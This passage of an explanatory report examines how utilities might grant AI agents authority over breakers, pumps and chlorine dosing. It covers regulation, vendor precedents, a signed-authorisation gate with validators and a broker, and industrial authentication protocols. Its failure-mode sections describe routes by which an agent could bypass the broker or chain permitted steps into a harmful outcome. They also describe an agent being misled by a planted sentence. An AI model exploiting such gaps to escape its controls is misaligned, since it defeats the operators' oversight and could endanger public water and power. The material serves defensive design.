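An AI agent cannot itself hold the authority to operate these systems, because NERC defines a system operator as an individual and the states license people. An agent can act only under the authority of a person who has it, as automatic generation control (AGC) does when it sends signals to generators while a certified operator chooses its mode and watches its output. On a plain reading of NERC's COM-002 standard, an agent's request to a neighbouring company's control room is only information until a qualified person adopts it as an instruction.

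The objections to certifying AI agents seem decisive for now, even though an agent might pass the written examination and can respond within seconds at any hour, and some small utilities struggle to find licensed staff. A certificate records an examination result and identifies someone whom a regulator can question, retrain or bar from the work, and who has a career to lose. A supplier can also replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the certificate would then describe software that no longer runs. A regulator could meet this last objection by tying approval to a fixed version of the model.

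If an agent only borrows authority, its permission has to trace back to a named person, who can't pass on more authority than she has. A shift operator responsible for one district cannot authorise an agent to switch breakers in another. The permission should end when her shift does, unless the next operator explicitly takes it over at the handover.

Anyone who delegates authority to an AI system also needs to understand that system. An operator's certificate to run a grid doesn't show that she can judge a language model. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a vendor's blog article for utilities, points out that NERC's cybersecurity standards were not written with self-learning or frequently updated AI in mind. It suggests that utilities ask who approves and certifies the models they use in operations, and how they will track updates. HSI has a commercial interest in the subject, but a utility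 that can't answer those questions has no one clearly responsible for its agent's authority.

### The December 2025 guidance

On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies in six other countries published the most direct official advice on how much authority to give AI. The guidance is voluntary and does not change existing legal duties. The agencies advise utilities to limit AI's active control of OT where no human is in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delay. They do not forbid such control or specify how much is too much.

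The agencies hold humans ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning the physical safety of people and property around the equipment. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Deciding whether to ignore a low-chlorine alarm is clearly a safety decision, unlike scheduling the repainting of a pump house. Setting a chlorine target falls between the two, since it affects both the chemical bill and the people who drink the water. A utility can have engineers make the safety decision by setting the permitted band, then let the agent choose a target within it.

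Where AI only makes recommendations, CISA suggests sending them through the plant's existing process for approving changes. It urges more caution where AI influences control directly, because a problem can escalate before the operators know about it. If the AI is changing control logic, CISA recommends adding points at which a human must intervene. A safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the plant's state could trigger this intervention. In practice, this combines a standing permission with approval of each command. For example, an agent might make small adjustments to the chlorine target on its own while two analysers agree, but need an operator's approval as soon as they differ by more than 0.1 milligrams per litre.

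The agencies also want logs to record the AI under its own identity, separate from any person's or machine's account. Otherwise, if an agent worked through an operator's login, the logs would show the operator giving orders she never saw. The agencies recommend that contracts let the utility switch AI features off, and that vendors tell customers when they discover that a product may act inappropriately. The plant should set thresholds at which it returns to control without AI.

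They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand. This risk applies to every arrangement that depends on people, because the same staff have to judge the agent's proposals and take over when it fails. A utility could find that its human safeguard has weakened during years without a failure.

The guidance sets no acceptable error rate and does not list actions an agent should never take. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT rather than OT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires. The document therefore lists what a utility has to decide when it sets the scope of a particular agent, but leaves most of those decisions open. Guidance on the use of AI published in May 2025 by Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, likewise created no new duties.

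### The EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further by passing a law, the AI Act, which places duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. Point 2 of Annex III, which lists such systems, covers AI meant to be a safety component in running electricity, gas, heating or water supplies, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The duties for systems on the Annex III list now start on 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

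McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing from another law firm, explains that systems already in use on that date stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly. For agents, it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model, which a supplier may do every few months, counts as a significant change. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030, which may matter to town-owned waterworks.

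#### Whether an optimising agent is a safety component

Utilities will probably adopt many agents as tools for saving energy or chemicals, so it matters whether the Act covers optimisers. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system can be a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce a risk to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them, whatever its purpose. An agent that reduces chlorine dosing to save money seems to meet the second condition, because water with too little chlorine can make people ill.

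But for infrastructure, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) propose a narrower test, under which a system is a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting a dangerous condition, preventing harm or supervising another safety system. The draft excludes systems that only improve efficiency or cost and have no direct protective function. Read literally, this excludes the chlorine agent.

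The Commission treats household appliances differently. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that software for making a gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component, even if its maker describes it only as an energy saver, because a failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Appliances fall under a different part of the Act, but the definition of a safety component is the same. It is hard to see why the definition should cover an optimiser that could poison one household but not one that could harm a whole town.

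The Commission's own examples do not settle the matter:

| AI system in the draft | High-risk? | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes | It directly limits harm to road users |
| Analyses traffic flow but triggers no changes | No | It only provides insight |
| Acts as a sensor in water-pressure monitoring | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |
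| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It concerns critical functions |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | It only adds to the operator's information |
| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several and does not act itself |
| Forecasts imbalances on the grid | No | It has no direct link to harm, though an error could affect stability |

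The two systems that detect anomalies in grid data are almost the same product. If the operator's check is what separates them, that is hard to reconcile with another part of the draft. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, in the Commission's view, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

None of the systems in the water or electricity examples changes a set point or opens a breaker. The nearest comparison is probably the traffic-light system, which acts on equipment directly and can hurt people when it is wrong. The Commission also treats a traffic controller whose main benefit is better traffic flow as high-risk, because a malfunction could cause collisions. By that reasoning, an agent that runs pumps or breakers could be a safety component even if its purpose is to save money. A utility would take a considerable legal risk if it relied on calling such an agent an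 "optimiser" to avoid the Act.

The draft limits its duties in other ways. They apply only if a member state has designated the utility as a "critical entity" under a separate directive, so the same agent could be high-risk at one waterworks and not at the next. Small works are presumably the least likely to be designated, and they may also have the fewest staff to supervise an agent. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. This makes engineering sense, since an independent relay makes an agent's mistake less dangerous. But to support the utility's case for exemption, somebody has to demonstrate that the backup is independent of the agent.

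According to Mondaq, the Commission would assess linked systems as a whole, including agents that coordinate their actions towards a high-risk purpose. If a vendor split an agent into one program that plans the switching and another that sends the commands, the two would still count as a single system.

All this could change. The European Commission states in the companion document, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The public consultation on the draft closed on 23 June 2026.

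#### What human oversight would require

*Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the provider of a high-risk agent to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A later paragraph in *Article 14 human oversight* requires the oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the measures into the system or identify measures for the utility to put in place.

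Article 14 does not require a person to approve every command an agent issues. A standing permission could satisfy it if the operator can follow what the agent is doing, override it and stop it. This standard is looser than CISA's advice to keep a human in the loop, and probably more realistic for a dosing loop.

The Act's introductory text comes closer to the idea of a gate. It states that high-risk systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*). An instruction in an agent's prompt to stay below 1.2 milligrams per litre would be a poor way to meet this, because the model may ignore it. A limit in a PLC that the agent cannot change would be much better.

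### How far deployment has gone

The best-known cases of AI controlling physical equipment come from outside the power and water utilities. In 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind used machine learning to recommend settings for the cooling systems in Google's data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. In 2018 the companies announced that the software was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use and chose the best one within the safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked each action before carrying it out, and operators could take back control at any time. The companies reported energy savings of about 12% at first and about 30% after some months. In later trials at two other facilities, with the building-controls company Trane, they reported savings of about 9% and 13%.

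The Japanese automation company Yokogawa gave AI control of a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days in early 2022. The software adjusted valves that staff had operated by hand because conventional controllers had not been able to control the process. The plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, adopted the system permanently in 2023, after about a year of use. Yokogawa reported that the system used about 40% less steam than manual operation.

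Both companies moved in stages to a standing permission and kept conventional controls underneath. Both steps are useful precedents for a utility. But the software was much narrower than the agents now on offer. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions score best, and it chose values for a fixed set of controls. It could not read a work order or decide to try a different pump. A failure would also have threatened mainly servers or a batch of chemicals, rather than a town's water.

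The results also come from the companies that built or sold the systems. The savings may well be real, but a utility would also want to know how often the local controls rejected an action and how often an operator took over, which such announcements rarely report. Even if Yokogawa's system ran for 35 days without a fault, that record could not rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate of about one fault every 12 days. Its later year of use is better evidence, provided that someone recorded the faults.

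Most of the AI on record at utilities gives advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes tools that give operators forecasts, real-time information and recommendations to help them decide faster. A working group at CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, studied AI in grid operation from 2022 to 2024. It hoped AI could ease data overload and the growing mental load on operators, among other problems, and an advisory tool can address both without any authority over equipment. Utility Dive, a trade publication, quotes a director at the Electric Power Research Institute who says that executives who doubted AI five years ago now use it in innovative projects, which is evidence of enthusiasm but doesn't show that utilities have delegated control to AI.

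The clearest exception is a kind of small, old-fashioned predictive model that some PLCs run. CISA lists load balancing and keeping equipment in a known safe state among the tasks of these models. They act close to the equipment, but engineers fixed their tasks in advance.

Krans and Idzikowski describe a typical early use of language-model agents. An agent notices that a machine's failures follow the number of cycles it has run rather than the time since its last service, and recommends a different maintenance schedule. An operator then reviews the evidence and decides. Krans and Idzikowski expect the next stage to be tests of agents' recommendations on simulated plants, followed by limited autonomy in narrow processes where mistakes would do little harm. In hazardous plants they expect human oversight to remain however well an agent performs, because a model that is reliable in normal conditions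 can fail at physical extremes. An agent's past performance is therefore the weakest guide in an emergency, when its speed would be most useful.

The water sector appears to be at a similar point. *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector*, a Water Online column of 30 September 2026, announces a forthcoming guide to the safe use of AI by utilities. It describes a debate split between promises that generative AI will transform everything and warnings about connecting it to critical infrastructure. The stated aim is to establish what a utility should be doing with generative AI today, which suggests that many utilities have not yet settled even the uses that involve no control of equipment.

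Researchers have given AI much more freedom in simulation. The French grid operator RTE has run the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, in which programs control a simulated grid to keep it from collapsing. A program can black out that grid thousands of times while it learns. The results help researchers compare methods, but a simulated substation lacks real conditions such as crews working on the line, permits that somebody forgot to enter and analysers that have drifted since calibration.

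No published independent evaluation appears to cover a language-model agent with standing authority over breakers, pumps or chemical doses at a working utility, though some utilities may be running such agents privately. A utility that wants to grant this authority now would have to produce most of the evidence itself, starting by giving the agent a narrow scope and recording every proposal the gates refuse.

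## What a signed authorisation contains and how it is checked

A gate can enforce a permission only if software can read and verify it. A signed authorisation makes this possible by recording what was approved, while a password shows only who logged in.

### What a signature proves

A person who signs digitally holds two mathematically linked keys, each a very long number. She keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who needs to check her signatures. To sign a record, her software calculates a digest, a short number that depends on every character of the record, and processes it with the private key to produce the signature. The gate calculates the digest again and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches it. If somebody has changed a feed of 20 grams to 200 since she signed, the digest will differ and the test will fail.

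The gate must also identify the key's owner. *DNP3 Secure Authentication v5* (2011), a specification for protecting SCADA messages, lets a trusted authority sign each user's public key. The result is a key certificate, usually valid for a limited period.

A valid signature shows that somebody used a particular private key and that nobody has altered the record since. It doesn't show that the feed is safe, that the flow reading behind it was right, or that the engineer read the record before she signed it.

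### From a proposal to a signed authorisation

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, preprint, June 2026) describes a complete chain from an agent's proposal to a signed authorisation and its execution. The paper uses "sovereign" to mean that an organisation controls its own rules, keys, records and execution, even if an outside supplier provides the model. It is written for cloud computing, where agents restart services and change firewall rules, but a waterworks could use much the same design.

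Suppose the chlorine analyser at a works is out of service for cleaning. The dosing loop can't run without it, so an agent proposes a fixed feed of 20 grams of chlorine a minute. The flow is 10,000 litres a minute, so this feed gives the intended 2 milligrams per litre (mg/L).

The agent has no login for the pump and can only submit its proposal. A compiler turns the proposal into a "typed contract", a form with fixed fields for the equipment, the action, the conditions that must hold beforehand, the expected result and how to undo it. Here the contract might name dosing pump 2, a feed of 20 grams a minute, a flow between 9,500 and 10,500 litres a minute, and a return to automatic dosing after one hour.

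A collector then gathers the evidence for the action, such as the flow reading, the cleaning ticket and the pump's current setting, and calculates a digest of it. The digest identifies the exact evidence the approvers relied on, but nobody can recover that evidence from the digest, so the utility has to store the evidence as well.

#### Scoring the consequences

Next, a scorer rates how much harm the contract *C* could do:

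R(C) = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

B is the "blast radius", or how many services and resources the action affects. P is the extra privilege it needs, D the sensitivity of any data it exposes, I the difficulty of reversing it, and U the uncertainty in the evidence. The Greek letters are weights, which engineers tune by replaying past incidents and comparing the scores with experts' judgements.

Two of the five terms, data exposure and new privileges, suit cloud systems better than waterworks, because a chlorine command involves neither. Suppose each term runs from 0 to 10 and has a weight of 0.2. The fixed feed might rate 10 for blast radius, because it reaches a whole town, and 10 for irreversibility, because nobody can recall water that people have drunk. It might rate 2 for uncertainty, because the analyser is out. With 0 for the other two terms, its total is 4.4. A data export that rates 5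 on every term scores 5, so it counts as the more serious action.

He and Yu address this by letting a utility's policy require stricter approval for a whole class of action, which a low score cannot override. For breakers and chemical doses, a sensible policy would set the minimum level of approval by type of command and let the score only raise it.

The score and the policy together determine one of six autonomy levels. The water examples below are illustrations.

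| Level | What He and Yu require | Possible use at a waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| L0, advisory | The agent can only read | Report a trend in chlorine readings |
| L1, manual draft | The agent drafts the contract and an operator submits it | Prepare a filter wash |
| L2, bounded autonomous | Automatic policy checks, for local and reversible actions | Move a chlorine target within a narrow band |
| L3, governed autonomous | Evidence and automated validators | Change from the duty pump to the standby pump |
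| L4, high-stakes autonomous | Validators, human signatures and revocation checks | Set a fixed chlorine feed while the analyser is out |
| L5, prohibited | Always refused | Disable the shutdown for high chlorine |

#### Collecting the approvals

The validators are separate programs that receive the contract and the evidence and vote on whether the action makes sense. They may use AI models themselves, and they hold no credentials for the equipment. In He and Yu's tests, a proposal needed two votes out of three, and a specialist security validator could veto it.

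Suppose each of the three validators approves one bad proposal in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two approve the same bad proposal is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8% (ignoring the veto). If all three make the same mistakes, the chance is 10%. He and Yu call for validators with different model architectures and prompts, but accept that models with similar training may still miss the same unusual error.

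Each validator and each human approver signs the contract and the evidence digest together, so nobody can attach an approval to another contract or reuse it with different evidence.

A component called the airlock collects these approvals and applies the admission rule:

admit C = policy AND evidence AND assurance AND authority

Four conditions must all be met. The policy must permit this kind of action on this equipment. The evidence must exist, be fresh and come from a trusted source. The proposal must have received every approval its level requires. The identity that will execute the action, the time limit and the revocation status must all be valid.

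If the contract passes, the airlock signs the authorisation, which He and Yu call a Sovereign Assurance Certificate. It has twelve fields:

| Field | Entry for the chlorine feed |
|---|---|
| Contract | Pump 2, 20 g a minute, flow of 9,500 to 10,500 litres a minute, automatic dosing again after one hour |
| Evidence digest | The number calculated from the flow reading, cleaning ticket and pump setting |
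| Consequence score | 4.4 |
| Autonomy level | L4, which the policy sets for every fixed feed |
| Approval path | Validators and people |
| Validators' signatures | Two or three signed votes |
| Human signatures | The shift operator and the duty engineer |
| Execution identity | An account that can write only to pump 2 |
| Validity window | 10:00 to 10:15 |
| Policy version | The dosing rules in force that day |
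| Revocation epoch | 41 |
| Airlock's signature | Made with the airlock's private key |

The same mechanism can handle a standing permission. An engineer writes the permitted band into the policy, and the airlock then issues a separate authorisation for each small adjustment without involving a person.

### The checks just before execution

The plant can change between signing and execution, so He and Yu put a second component, the broker, next to the equipment's control interface. Only the broker can obtain credentials for the equipment, and it runs seven checks before using them.

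If the flow falls to 5,000 litres a minute at 10:05, after everybody has signed, the same 20 grams would give 4 mg/L, twice the intended dose.

| Check | What the broker tests | Result after the flow halves |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The airlock signed this record and nobody has changed it | Passes |
| Contract match | The command is the one in the authorisation | Passes, since the feed is still 20 g |
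| Validity window | The present time is within the limits | Passes until 10:15 |
| Revocation | The epoch is still the current one | Passes, unless somebody has cancelled it |
| Policy version | The rules have not changed since signing | Passes |
| Changed state | The plant still matches the evidence, within a set margin | **Fails**: 5,000 is far from 10,000 |
| Credentials | The broker can obtain the limited account for pump 2 | Not reached |

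Only the changed-state check should stop the command. A shorter validity window would make the problem rarer but would not eliminate it, because the flow can halve within a minute of signing if a pump trips.

That check needs a fresh flow reading, because otherwise the broker would compare the old evidence with itself. If SCADA collects the flow once a minute, the broker can miss a change that happened 30 seconds ago. Engineers also have to choose a margin wide enough that normal flow fluctuations don't block commands, but a margin of 20% would let the dose reach 2.5 mg/L.

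The quantity an engineer chooses to sign can matter as much as its value, because the check ends once the command has gone out. If the flow halves at 10:20, the pump will keep feeding 20 grams a minute and the dose will rise to 4 mg/L. It would be safer to authorise a ratio of 2 milligrams per litre and have the PLC adjust the feed to the flow, which in this case would cut the feed to 10 grams a minute.

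#### Cancelling an authorisation

The revocation epoch is a counter. Each authorisation carries the counter's value from when the airlock signed it, and the broker refuses any authorisation with an older value than the current one. To cancel everything outstanding, the utility raises the counter, for example from 41 to 42. In He and Yu's design, the utility can also suspend one class of action or one part of the system, and the airlock then also refuses new proposals for that class or part. Suitable triggers include a lost data feed, a change of policy, a suspected key leak, or an operator's emergency hold.

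If the broker cannot obtain the current epoch, perhaps because a network link is down, it refuses everything at L3 and L4. At a waterworks, a refusal leaves the last set point in force, which may or may not be safe.

Revoking an authorisation cannot undo a command that the broker has already carried out. If the operators cancel the chlorine authorisation at 10:20, pump 2 keeps feeding until somebody sends a new command or the hour runs out.

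None of the seven checks records whether the broker has already used an authorisation. Repeating "set the feed to 20 grams" changes nothing, but repeating "add 2 grams" brings the total added to 4 grams. The changed-state check might catch the repeat if it also compares the pump's setting. The broker should also keep a list of used authorisations for relative commands such as "add 2 grams", or the utility should forbid such commands.

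### What the prototype measured

He and Yu built a prototype and ran 500 sample contracts through it five times each. Three engineers had independently labelled each contract with the decision and approval path they expected.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Admission by policy rules alone, median | 1.84 milliseconds |
| Admission with three validators, median and 95th percentile | 185 and 380 milliseconds |
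| Broker's check of the signature and epoch, median | 0.15 milliseconds |
| Time for a revocation to reach the brokers, 95th percentile | 12.4 milliseconds |
| Contracts routed as the engineers expected | 96.8% |
| Unsafe admissions | 0.4% |
| Reduction in human approvals, compared with approving everything | 68.2% |
| Records complete enough to replay the decision | 100% |
| Storage per action, mean | 3.4 kilobytes |

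The whole system ran on one workstation. The targets were simulated cloud services, and their evidence came from recorded or synthetic data. He and Yu did not connect the prototype to a PLC, pump or breaker, and they describe the results as preliminary.

The times suggest that cryptography would not be the slow part for most commands. The 0.15 milliseconds excludes fetching a new flow reading from a distant pumping station, which could take thousands of times longer. Storage is not a problem either, since an agent that acts every five minutes would produce about 360 megabytes of records a year.

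The ten unsafe admissions, 0.4% of 2,500 attempts, are more troubling. The same 500 contracts ran five times, so the ten could be two contracts that got through every time. At that rate, an agent making 288 proposals a day would get about one unsafe action a day past the gate, though the rate can't be carried over to a waterworks because the sample consisted of changes to cloud systems, code and data. The result does show that a correctly signed authorisation can still be wrong, even in a test the designers ran themselves.

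### What industrial protocols already prove

Utilities were checking commands before AI agents arrived. Their methods prove less than He and Yu's authorisation does, but manufacturers have built them into real equipment.

The oldest is select-before-operate, the two-step command for breakers. According to Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security*, the IEC 61850 version also requires the device to refuse requests for a control from every other client once one client has selected it. A client is a program connected to the device, such as the SCADA server. The device also monitors the resulting status and sends a message to end the sequence. "Enhanced security" here does not involve cryptography.

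Select-before-operate shows that the same client sent both messages about the same breaker and keeps two clients from interfering with each other. It doesn't show who is using the client. It is also less useful with an agent than with a person. An operator who has selected breaker 241 has a moment to notice that she wanted 214, while a program can send both messages within milliseconds and repeat the mistake in the second.

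#### Authenticated DNP3

DNP3 is the most widely used utility communications protocol in North America, according to EPRI's *DNP3 (IEEE Std 1815TM) Secure Authentication Implementation and Migration Guide* (2014). Basic DNP3 gives an RTU no way to check who sent a command, but an extension called Secure Authentication adds one.

When an RTU that uses the extension receives a control command, it replies with a challenge that contains random data and a sequence number. The master station, usually the SCADA server, uses a secret session key to calculate a message authentication code from the challenge and the command, then sends the code back. The RTU repeats the calculation with the same key and carries out the command only if the two codes match. Because the random data is new each time, an attacker cannot record a valid "open" command and replay it later. In a faster mode, the master station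 sends the command and its code in one message, using the previous challenge and a higher sequence number.

*Secure Authentication in the Grid* (Cremers, Dehnel-Wild and Milner, 2017) analyses version 5 of this extension with Tamarin, a program that searches for logical flaws in security protocols. The design met its goals of preventing impersonation, altered messages and replays, even against an attacker with full control of the network. The paper also shows that an attack reported by earlier researchers doesn't work against the standard. The proof assumes unbreakable cryptography and correct implementation, and it leaves out the optional public-key mode. The paper also notes that the standard has no explicit concept of authorisation, so an RTU can establish that a command is genuine but not that anyone was entitled to give it.

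The extension doesn't reliably identify the person either. The 2011 specification was meant to let an RTU identify the user behind each message by giving each user a separate key. The chair of the task force that develops the protocol explains in *Authentication of individual users in DNP3 Secure Authentication* (2019) why this failed. The master station had to know every user's key, so it could impersonate any of them. Most device makers had never built the feature, and the committee declared it obsolete. An RTU therefore cannot distinguish an agent's command from an operator's if both go through the same master station.

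Another drawback of a shared key is that both ends can produce the same code, so a stored message doesn't prove which of them created it. A digital signature proves this, because only one party holds the private key. After an accident, this would help investigators establish whether the agent's broker or a person's account issued a command.

Version 6 is supposed to add a protocol for managing what each master station may do. Progress has been slow. IEEE, the engineering body that publishes the DNP3 standard, authorised a revision in 2015. The 2012 edition (IEEE, 2012) became inactive in March 2023, and the DNP Users Group's *Cybersecurity Program* lists ballot documents for the standard from 2025.

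#### The IEC 62351 family

IEC 62351 is a family of international security standards for power systems. Part 5, a technical specification (IEC, 2009), specifies how to authenticate commands between control centres and distant stations, and DNP3 Secure Authentication uses the same method. The 2020 edition of Part 6 (IEC, 2020) adds message authentication and replay protection for traffic inside IEC 61850 substations, including GOOSE messages. Part 3 covers encrypted connections.

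Part 8, for which IEC (2025) has circulated a draft revision, comes closest to authorisation. It covers access by role, so a device might accept breaker commands from a switching operator but only data requests from a maintenance engineer. A role is still much broader than a contract, because it can allow someone to operate breakers without specifying which breaker, when, or whether the parallel line must be in service.

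| Method | What a successful check proves | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Select-before-operate | The same client selected and operated the same device | The client's identity and its right to act |
| DNP3 Secure Authentication | A holder of the shared key sent this command, unaltered and not a replay | The person or agent behind the master station, and permission for the action |
| IEC 62351 part 6 | A substation message is genuine and fresh | Whether the message is appropriate |
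| IEC 62351 part 8 | The sender's role covers this type of command | Whether anyone approved this command now |
| He and Yu's authorisation | The airlock admitted this contract on this evidence, and nobody has revoked it | The truth of the evidence and the physical safety of the action |

The broker can verify the authorisation and then send the command over DNP3 with Secure Authentication, so that nobody can alter it undetected on its way to the RTU. Without Secure Authentication, an attacker on the radio link could wait for an authorised command and change the breaker number.

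### Equipment that cannot verify a signature

Many utilities could not turn on these protections immediately. Most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, according to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide by CISA and four other US government departments and agencies. "Zero trust" means that a system keeps checking who is making a request, even when the request comes from inside its own network.

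As of 2026, utilities still make little use of secure protocols, and incompatibility between products is only part of the reason. In a 2014 EPRI test, products from eleven vendors completed 162 of 192 planned scenarios in three days and showed only two incompatibilities. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises CISA's interviews with operators, some of whom said that upgrading a component could cost as much as the component itself. Others feared that an expired key certificate would make equipment drop an important safety message. Responsibility is also often split between operators, who look after the field devices, and a separate security team, which looks after the keys.

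CISA recommends prioritising signing over encryption. Signing prevents an attacker from moving a valve with a forged command, while encryption hides information such as the valve's position, which is usually of little use to an attacker. Signed messages also remain readable, so an expired key certificate need not stop operations.

This advice needs care with agents, because both key certificates and authorisations can expire. If an RTU's key certificate expires, it may be right to raise an alarm and keep accepting readings. But the broker must refuse a command when the agent's authorisation has expired, because the time limit is part of what the engineer approved. A utility that sets its software to ignore all expiry dates, as some operators have at first considered doing, would disable both expiry checks.

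For devices too old to support any of this, CISA recommends placing a gateway in front. The gateway verifies the protected message and passes an ordinary one to the device. The cable between them remains unprotected, so the gateway should be in the same locked cabinet as the RTU. If the gateway is at the control centre, anyone who can reach the long-distance link can send the RTU a plain command, and the RTU will execute it.

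CISA also lists measures that limit who can reach the old device, including network segmentation, physical barriers, separate monitoring and simple role-based access. Some PLCs let engineers allow or forbid writing to each data point. At a waterworks, engineers could give the broker write access only to the chlorine feed, and this limit would hold even if the broker developed a fault.

Certain protection messages under IEC 61850 must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators told CISA that slow processors might miss that limit if they also had to handle signatures. An agent has no reason to send such messages, so a utility can leave fast protection traffic unchanged and require authorisation only on the agent's route.

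### How a signed authorisation can fail

#### Stolen keys

Anyone who copies the airlock's private key can authorise any action. Raising the revocation epoch does not help, because the thief can write the new number into a fresh authorisation. The utility has to replace the key and give every broker the new public key.

Only the airlock verifies the approvers' own signatures. The broker's seven checks do not include them, so a thief with the airlock's key could invent the human approvals too. If the broker also verified the shift operator's signature for L4 actions, the thief would need a second key from a different place. Keeping private keys in hardware that signs with them but never releases them makes them harder to copy, though an intruder who controls the airlock could still use that hardware to sign.

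Future quantum computers could also break today's common public-key methods, so utilities may have to replace those methods during the life of equipment they are buying now. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) explains that secure communication often depends on public keys even where shared keys protect most of the data. A broker would therefore be a poor purchase if its signature method could not be updated.

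#### False evidence with a valid signature

Suppose the flow meter sticks at 10,000 litres a minute while the real flow is 5,000. The meter signs its reading, the collector includes it, and the approvers sign a feed of 20 grams a minute. Before execution, the broker takes a new reading, which is also 10,000. Every check passes and the town receives 4 mg/L.

He and Yu acknowledge that their system can reject evidence that is unsigned or malformed, but not a false reading from an authorised source. The changed-state check detected the sudden fall in flow only because the meter was working. To detect a stuck meter, the broker needs evidence from a different instrument, such as a second meter downstream or a sensor that shows how fast a tank is filling.

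#### Routes around the broker

He and Yu prove that an agent cannot act without an authorisation if the equipment accepts changes only from the broker. Cloud services can enforce this condition through their own login systems. Older RTUs often cannot, so OT engineers have to enforce it by other means.

The utility has to look for routes to the RTU that bypass the broker, such as a supplier's modem, an engineer's laptop, a second SCADA client, or an operator's workstation with the agent installed. CISA warns that people can bridge a supposedly isolated network and misconfigure a virtual one. For remote access, it recommends a single hardened entry point with multifactor authentication, and opening a supplier's connection only during agreed maintenance periods. The utility can test for a bypass by sending a harmless command from the agent's machine straight to the RTU. If the RTU carries it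 out, the agent can act without going through the broker.

Staff need one way around the broker in an emergency. CISA insists on this access, for instance through a short-lived "break-glass" account that leaves a detailed record, because strict access rules must not stop staff from making the plant safe. By contrast, He and Yu prefer to send emergency actions through the same gate with tighter limits, since a bypass loses the evidence needed to hold anyone accountable. CISA has the better argument for human staff at a power or water utility, because the gate itself may have failed. An AI agent doesn't need a break-glass account, and staff should keep the password where the agent can't read it.

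#### Permissions that are too broad

An authorisation that allows a chlorine feed of 0 to 60 grams a minute offers little protection, even with a valid signature. At a water flow of 10,000 litres a minute, the top of the range gives a dose of 6 mg/L, and at 5,000 litres a minute it gives 12 mg/L. Somebody may have chosen such a wide range to cover every season without having to rewrite the authorisation.

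Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes a water treatment plant where an agent inherits a general permission to "manage water systems" from whoever deployed it. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, and recommends temporary credentials that name both the person and the agent. For physical systems, he suggests that they expire after 5 to 60 minutes. Naming both solves the problem of an agent acting through an operator's login and leaving the operator's name in the record.

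But the credential in his example permits "actuator:write" at a manufacturing company's interface without specifying an actuator or a maximum value. An agent could use it to send any feed rate until the credential expired, so something else would still have to set the limits. He and Yu's arrangement is safer in this respect because the agent never holds a credential that works on the equipment. An agent misled by a planted sentence can only submit a bad proposal.

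Broad permissions also grow over time, because refusals frustrate people and widening the range is the easiest remedy. He and Yu suggest limits on each agent's autonomy level and regular audits of the records. Comparing the permitted range with the values the agent has used would be a good start. If the feed has stayed between 15 and 25 grams for a year, there is no need to permit 60 grams.

#### Permitted steps that do harm together

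If the policy lets an agent raise the chlorine feed by up to 10% at a time, eight steps can more than double it, from 20 grams a minute to about 43 (20 × 1.1⁸). The changed-state check passes each time because every new authorisation carries new evidence that includes the latest feed. An absolute maximum or a limit on the total change in a day would stop this series.

A series of different actions is harder to catch. An agent might take one analyser out of service for cleaning, raise an alarm threshold to stop nuisance alarms, and then switch the pump to a fixed feed. Each step could be routine and permitted, but together they leave the works dosing without feedback from the analyser and with a less sensitive alarm.

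He and Yu begin with a similar problem. In their example, an agent trying to restore a service opens a firewall, rotates passwords, rolls back software and exports logs, and the combination is worse than any one step. Their admission rule still evaluates one contract at a time. It can take earlier steps into account only if the collector includes them in the evidence and someone has written a policy or built a validator to detect the combination.

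A utility can reduce the risk by authorising a complete procedure with a fixed sequence of steps, as in a switching order. For actions outside a procedure, the policy can name pairs that must never be in force together, such as a fixed chlorine feed and a raised alarm threshold. Engineers can write such rules only for the combinations they think of. To catch the others, a gate has to predict the plant's state after the next command, given everything the agent has already changed.

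## Checking the physical effect of a command before release

A command to open a breaker can be authorised and well formed and still overload another line. To catch this, a consequence check runs the command on a computer model of the plant and refuses it if the model predicts that it would breach a limit.

The prediction starts from the latest measurements, so it accounts for changes the agent has already made. If the agent disconnected a power line this morning, this afternoon's prediction starts without that line.

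### The release rule

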